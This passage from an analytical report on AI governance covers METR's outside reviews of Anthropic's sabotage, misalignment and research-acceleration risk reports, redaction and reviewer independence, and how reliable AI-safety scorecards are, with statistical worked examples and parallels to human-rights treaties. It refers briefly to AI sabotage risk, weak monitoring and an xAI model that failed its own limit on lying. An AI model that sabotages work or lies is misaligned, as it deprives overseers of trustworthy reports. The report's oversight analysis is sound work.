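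### Reviews since the proposal

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews. In the reviews it has published since then, METR has mostly tested companies' claims about risk rather than their compliance.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), accompanied *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which also came with a review by two of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. For its March 2026 review of a later sabotage report, METR (2026) received an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

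In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough to pose that risk. Anthropic then prepared a revised text, and METR published a second review of it but told readers to rely on the original. This is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes after a review and leave no trace of them.

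METR has also reviewed several companies at once, assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's summary, reposted by backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company first got a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

The closest thing to a compliance check came in November, when METR considered whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on this point. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added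 that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

Readers of the public version couldn't tell that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed a threshold that triggers several duties. The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The review may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic was also preparing a prospectus, which gave it other reasons to be careful.

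### Redaction

| METR review, 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit; METR signed off on the final text |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| November, speed of AI research | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

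The September terms come from a METR note on independence (2026), and the November terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Redaction was heaviest where reviewers had the most access, which makes sense because reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fairly good reason here, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research also shows competitors how to do it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. They can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence well, and METR acknowledged that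 much of it had several plausible readings.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the debate, and anyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly with the companies. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and her own team published its methods but not its prompts or code.

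Secrecy does protect against a real danger, because information can leak from each additional reviewer. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information and treated both incidents as near misses.

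### Who picks and pays the reviewer

The company usually hires its own reviewer. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, that small auditors depend on those clients even more, and that a reviewer who sells the company other services has a further conflict of interest. However, reviewers need a good reputation, which gives them a reason to be impartial.

METR did its September evaluation under an unpaid agreement, which removes the simplest conflict of interest, the financial one, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are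 clearly better than the ones METR had agreed to earlier for the October review. But Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR fails any serious test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

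Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss. His doubts about bias are harder to square with METR's published findings, which include an inadequate survey, a miscounted answer, weak monitoring and a threshold that Anthropic may have crossed without saying so. A biased reviewer would probably have been less critical. Still, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion on risk each time, and there is no opinion from a reviewer Anthropic didn't choose to compare that with. Letting a regulator pick the reviewer would answer more of his objection than a stricter code of conduct for METR would.

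### Certifying weak rules

Even a fully independent compliance reviewer would have to apply the company's own rules, including one as lenient as xAI's limit on lying. The result also depends on which document the reviewer checks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's statutory framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he is right, a review against that framework could find Anthropic fully compliant without examining how it uses its most capable models inside the company. Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

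Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews of vague commitments could become box-ticking. They suggest that reviewers list every commitment too loose to assess, and that companies replace optional clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action. Publishing such a list would embarrass a company with a vague framework, which a simple verdict of "compliant" would make look better than it is. The list wouldn't reveal the weakness of a framework whose rules are precise but lax, like xAI's limit.

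Detecting a gap between principles and rules requires someone to review adequacy, and there is no agreed standard to review against. Cotra thinks the field still lacks the shared understanding of current risks and practices that it would need to write one. METR's October verdict was therefore expert judgement, not the result of an audit. It was more informative than a certificate of compliance would have been, since Anthropic could have followed every clause of its policy and still produced a report that was "far from adequate".

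## Which indicators can be trusted

METR's researchers could read evidence about Anthropic that other outsiders couldn't. Most people who want to compare a principle with practice have to rely on indicators, such as a point awarded for publishing a framework or a percentage score for its wording. Each indicator stands in for something outsiders can't observe. Four tests help judge how well an indicator does this.

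- Agreement: people who score the same item separately give the same answer.
- Validity: the item measures what it is supposed to measure, and not something else, such as a company's willingness to answer questionnaires.
- Resistance to show: a company or government can't easily earn the point without doing what the principle asks.
- Prediction: parties that score well today go on to behave better than those that score badly.

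An indicator can pass one test and fail the rest. For example, two people will nearly always agree on whether a company has posted a document called a safety framework, but the document may have no substance.

### How often scorers agree

Wang and colleagues had two people score all 480 items in their study of the White House commitments. The two scorers agreed on 363 items (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". Some of that agreement would have been due to chance because each item had only two possible scores.

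Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the scorers agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. To estimate pₑ, imagine two scorers who never read the evidence and pass 53% of items at random, roughly the share that passed in the final scores. They would both pass an item 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53) and both fail it 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree on about 50% of items. Then

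κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

By chance, the scorers would agree on about 241 of the 480 items. They agreed on 122 more than that, about half of the 239 further agreements possible. A common rule of thumb calls this proportion "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80.

The 53% pass rate is an assumption, since the two scorers' own rates could have been different before the team settled their disagreements. This has little effect on kappa, which would be 0.46 if both had passed 65% of items. The automatic passes on watermarking also have little effect. Eight companies that make no audio or images got 32 points that way, and if the scorers agreed on all of them, kappa for the remaining 448 items falls to about 0.48.

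A kappa of 0.51 is good enough to compare companies whose scores are far apart, but not those whose scores are close. The scorers disagreed on 117 items, or about seven of the 30 for each company. If those disagreements fell randomly in both directions, the two scorers' totals for the same company would typically differ by two or three points. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic is within that scorer error. OpenAI scored 21 points higher than Apple, and no plausible amount of scorer error would reverse that.

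The final scores are probably better than you would expect from kappa, because the whole team discussed every disagreement and published its evidence. But discussion can't make a vague item precise. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' wording, and ask what would count as satisfactory protection of children. A new team could settle on a different answer and apply it just as consistently.

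Wang and colleagues at least published an agreement figure, which neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has done for its own scores. The Institute could publish a kappa or similar statistic for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, can't have such a statistic, because its scores are the judgements of one person, its author. Stein-Perlman (2025) writes on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights are largely judgement calls. When a reader of his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked why the site had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them, he answered that they were much better than nothing.

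### Comparing two scorecards

If two scorecards measure the same quality, they should rank companies in roughly the same order. Eight companies appear in both the White House study and SaferAI's scores for framework texts.

| Company | Framework text | White House study | Rank, text | Rank, White House | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
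| Meta | 21% | 67% | 3 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Google | 20% | 77% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | 5.5 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Companies with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. Spearman's rank correlation adds up the squared differences, which come to 11.5, and converts them to a scale on which 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With n companies,

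ρ = 1 − 6 × 11.5 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 69 / 504 ≈ 0.86

The correlation is strong, but the eight companies average 21% on framework text and 67% on the White House commitments. SaferAI chose a deliberately aspirational benchmark, while Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. OpenAI's scores of 33% and 83% are both accurate, but neither means much without the benchmark.

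The correlation of 0.86 is also weaker evidence of validity than it looks. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum hold the top six places in both columns. Among those six alone, the correlation falls to about 0.66, and two unrelated rankings of six companies would match at least that well nearly one time in ten. Much of the 0.86 therefore comes from the gap between Forum members and the other two companies.

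Forum members may be more careful about safety. They also have more staff to write safety documents, and the Forum has published technical reports partly to help with voluntary commitments, so its members had shared guidance on what to write. Wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern, because NVIDIA, one of the world's richest companies, ranks seventh of eight.

SaferAI had already worried about the effect of publication volume. Its 2024 ratings used everything that companies had published, including research papers. Stelling and colleagues then restricted the evidence to frameworks, partly because including more sources could favour larger companies, which publish more. The White House study still used the wider range of sources. A better check would be to count each company's safety publications and see how much of the correlation remains after controlling for that number, though a sample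 of eight companies is too small to settle much.

### Why Meta and Google change places

Meta and Google DeepMind swap places depending on who does the scoring.

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, risk identification only, July 2025 | 17% | 33% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall, 2025 | 20% | 5% |
| SaferAI, overall, the later paper | 20% | 21% |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks, July 2026 | C | C- |
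| AI Safety Index, overall, July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Most of the difference comes from what each scorer counts. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on how threats could cause harm and on monitoring a model after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, so Meta came out a point ahead. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also cover what companies do and publish outside their frameworks. For example, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta 0% for both.

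The scorecards are consistent here because Meta had written a slightly more explicit promise, while Google DeepMind had done more visible safety work. Someone who wants to know what a company would have to do under a law like SB 53 should look at the text score, and someone choosing an employer or a supplier should probably look at the other scores.

Scores on the same criteria also changed between rounds. A scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which uses SaferAI's criteria, gave Meta a 16-point lead over Google DeepMind on identifying risks. In the later paper Meta led by one point, 23% to 22%. Google DeepMind issued a new framework in September 2025, which may explain its gain. Meta's ten-point drop is harder to explain. The published weights imply that its score for modelling how risks lead to harm was about 70% in July, compared with 41% in the later paper. Stelling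 and colleagues don't list Meta among the companies that revised a framework during their study, so the scorers may have become stricter, and the drop may not reflect a retreat by Meta.

Rankings in the AI Safety Index changed even more. Google DeepMind was in the top three of eight companies in the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and it stayed there. But by July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, according to Axios. July was also the first time since the index began that xAI hadn't answered its survey. The fall may be deserved, since the reviewers had substantive complaints, including that they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from worse safety work and how much from not answering the survey.

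### Earning points for show

One practical way to apply the third test is to imagine a company that wants the point for an indicator but doesn't care about the goal, and to work out the easiest way for it to get the point. For "joins a forum that shares information", the company signs up to a consortium. For "publishes a framework", it has a lawyer write ten pages qualified with "may" and "as appropriate". For "lets an outside reviewer publish criticism without a veto", there is no easy way, because the company has to risk the criticism.

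Wang and colleagues defended their reliance on companies' own publications as fair because companies "control their scores" through what they disclose. The method is fair in that sense, but it also lets a company raise its score by writing better documents without changing its practices.

Three of the 30 items could not distinguish between the companies because all 16 scored the same on them. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know what a model can do. Every company also got the point for joining a forum, and none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

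Scoring can lead organizations to do more for show. Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to push companies to improve, but they also warn that it may encourage strong commitments made mainly for reputation. Something similar happened when Stanford researchers published their count of missing government inventories and agencies began posting documents, some of which were probably useful. An indicator is likely to be most informative the first time someone uses it, before anyone has a reason to write documents to satisfy it.

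### Whether good scores foresaw good conduct

The most important test of a text score is whether it predicts what a company will do, because a well-written promise means little if the company drops it under pressure. The obvious promise to check is the promise to stop development.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies contained conditions for halting development. In July 2026 the AI Safety Index reviewers concluded that four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Those four average 27% on SaferAI's text scores, while the other four (G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Magic) average 17%.

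The data can't show whether companies that score higher on the index keep their pledges more often. The usable sample is four companies, all of which retreated, and the comparison needs at least one company known to have kept its pledge. The apparent link between better text and retreat is also unreliable, because the index doesn't cover G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA or Magic, which may have retreated too.

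The timing of the scoring also differs between companies. SaferAI scored the Anthropic policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite, so this case tests whether the scores predict later changes. That policy scored highest in the sample, yet it lost its pause commitment within months. Google DeepMind weakened some of its wording during the scoring, so its case is a less clear test.

xAI provides a few more cases, none of them encouraging. METR includes it among nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, yet xAI released a coding model that failed its own limit on lying. Stelling and colleagues add that it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version, published the following month, had no such thresholds.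 Here the low text score, 16%, at least fits the conduct, but the conduct came first, so this is not a prediction.

A text score would also have missed Anthropic's pause in November 2026, because the policy then in force contained no general duty to pause. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because the reassuring messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their commercial conduct. Anthropic's case suggests that stated commitments can also understate a company's safety practice.

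An analyst could run a proper test with existing material by saving SaferAI's 780 published scores and checking a year later whether firmly worded clauses had survived more often than loose ones, and whether the company had acted on them. Because a company that rewrites its framework can change dozens of clauses at once, the effective sample would be closer to 12 cases than to hundreds.

### Constitutions and treaties

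Scholars of constitutions and human rights have compared promises with conduct for much longer and in far more cases, with decades of records from well over a hundred governments. Their results are a useful guide to what to expect.

David Law and Mila Versteeg's "Sham Constitutions" (2013) is the closest parallel to a gap score. According to Law's summary on I-CONnect, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012), the study compares the rights each constitution promises with how far the government upholds them. It covers personal integrity rights, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. The worst scores go to countries that promise a wide range of rights and fail to uphold them. Sudan came last, just behind Zimbabwe. Uganda, whose constitution a local legal scholar had called an illusory law, was not among the worst 25.

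Law points out that countries that promise little do not get very bad gap scores, however they behave. If one government promises 20 rights and upholds 12, while another promises four and upholds three, the first has a gap of eight and the second a gap of one, but people in the first country have four times as many working rights. The same problem affects scores for AI companies, as xAI's numerical limit on lying showed. A gap score therefore needs to appear with figures for how much the party promised and how well it behaves.

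Promising more can also make matters worse. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that a long list of rights gives a government excuses to ignore the ones it dislikes. They tested this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, cross-country data from 1946 to 2018, and a case study. New constitutions with many rights were associated with worse protection in practice than new constitutions with fewer. Nobody has checked whether companies behave like governments in this respect, but if they do, a scorecard that adds a point for every extra commitment could reward the wrong thing.

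Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, tested whether countries obey the human rights treaties they join, and whether joining predicts better conduct than one would otherwise expect. Her data cover 166 nations over nearly 40 years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair and public trials, civil liberties, and the political representation of women.

In Hathaway's simple comparison, countries that had ratified treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not, although breaches were common. When she accounted for other influences, such as economic development, war and democracy, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice overall, but ratification was associated with better practice in fully democratic nations. In a later article for general readers, she wrote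 that the torture practices of countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture were, on average, almost indistinguishable from those of other countries.

Governments with worse records may be more eager to sign treaties, and outsiders may learn more about violations in countries that have signed, so Hathaway doesn't conclude that treaties cause abuse. The second problem also applies to AI, because a company that searches its own logs and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks. Her own explanation is that governments ratify treaties partly to take a position. Where monitoring is weak and outside pressure is strong, a government can get credit for the position without acting on it.

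She contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule on payment restrictions, where information about compliance is easy to get. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that accepting this obligation had a significant effect on what governments did.

Later researchers disagreed with Hathaway about the average effect. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, used statistics and case studies to argue that ratification improves practice on average, because people inside the country use the treaty to press their government. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, found that the evidence increasingly suggests treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong, and may do least for people living under the most abusive governments. The three studies differ on how much a promise improves behavior, but each supports the idea that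 it helps more when somebody can see a breach and is in a position to complain.

This suggests that a text score should predict an AI company's conduct better for a framework with legal force and outside reviewers than for a voluntary one that nobody checks. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary and a statutory document, so an analyst could compare how well each company follows each one. The comparison would be imperfect because a company has an incentive to put its easiest promises in the statutory document.

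### What an index can do without predicting anything

Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights and on what they do to keep their promises. It is the closest precedent for the AI scorecards. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen, who examined the 2018 edition by reading the organisation's internal documents and interviewing people including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the index strengthened social movements by giving campaigners information that was easy to understand, newsworthy and flexible.

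Kogen's finding is evidence that an index can be useful, not that it is accurate. It doesn't establish that companies with higher scores treated their users better. But it fits the work on treaties, where promises seem to matter because people cite them. A scorecard with moderate agreement and unknown predictive power can still help a campaigner ask Mistral why it has no framework, but it is a poor basis for deciding that one company's models are safer than another's.

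### Grading the indicators

An A means an analyst can base a finding on the indicator alone. A B means it needs support from a second source, a C means it is useful mainly for deciding where to look, and a D means it is likely to mislead. There is no column for prediction because nobody seems to have properly tested the predictive power of any of these indicators.

| Indicator | Agreement | Validity | Resistance to show | Grade | Main reason |
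|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties coded by who must do what, with what sanction | Fair | Good for text | Fair | B | Finds real duties, but a duty can have a tiny scope or no enforcer |
| Topic codes for whole laws | Good on average | Poor for duties | Poor | C | The same code covers requiring a test and encouraging one |
| Counts of words such as "shall" | Perfect | Poor | Poor | D | A vague speech can outscore a strict ban |
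| Duty labels from a language model | Fair | Fair | Not tested | C | In one comparison, the model often found duties that didn't apply |
| Real events run through a law's definitions | Not measured | Good | Good | A | The Hugging Face attack exposed a limit that the headline hid |
| Number of enforcement cases | Good | Poor | Poor | D | Perfect compliance and blind officials can produce the same number |
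| Independent recheck of a regulator's sample | Not measured | Good | Good | A | New York's auditors found 17 potential breaches where the city had found one |
| Audits that employers post online | Good | Poor | Poor | C | A missing audit may mean no tool, an exempt tool or a breach |
| Government tasks with deadlines | Fair | Good | Fair | B | A missed deadline is firm evidence, but "not known" is not |
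| Country scores for frameworks and action | Not measured | Fair | Poor | C | One expert per country, and a consultation can count as action |
| Whether a company has published a framework | Good | Narrow | Poor | B | Settles whether the company kept a promise to publish, and nothing more |
| SaferAI's scores for framework text | Not published | Good for text | Fair | B | Readers can check every score against a quotation |
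| White House commitment scores | Moderate (κ ≈ 0.51) | Fair | Poor | C | Automatic passes, and companies control the evidence |
| AI Safety Index grades | Not published | Fair | Fair | C | Uses journalism, but has no fixed weights and keeps individual grades secret |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Not examined here | Good for openness | Fair | B | Measures how openly a company builds models, not how safely |
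| Clause-by-clause comparison of two versions | Not measured | Good | Good | A | The old and new words are public, whatever the company calls the change |
| Release checked against a public number | Good | Good | Fair | A | Anyone can repeat the test, though a company may tune a model to pass |
| Release checked against a vague trigger | Poor | Fair | Poor | C | Usually ends in "ambiguous" or "unverifiable" |
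| Incident counts that companies volunteer | Poor | Poor | Poor | D | OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents to the public and more than 80 to California |
| Outside review with inside access | Not measured | Good | Good | B | The best evidence on conduct, but the company controls access and some redactions |
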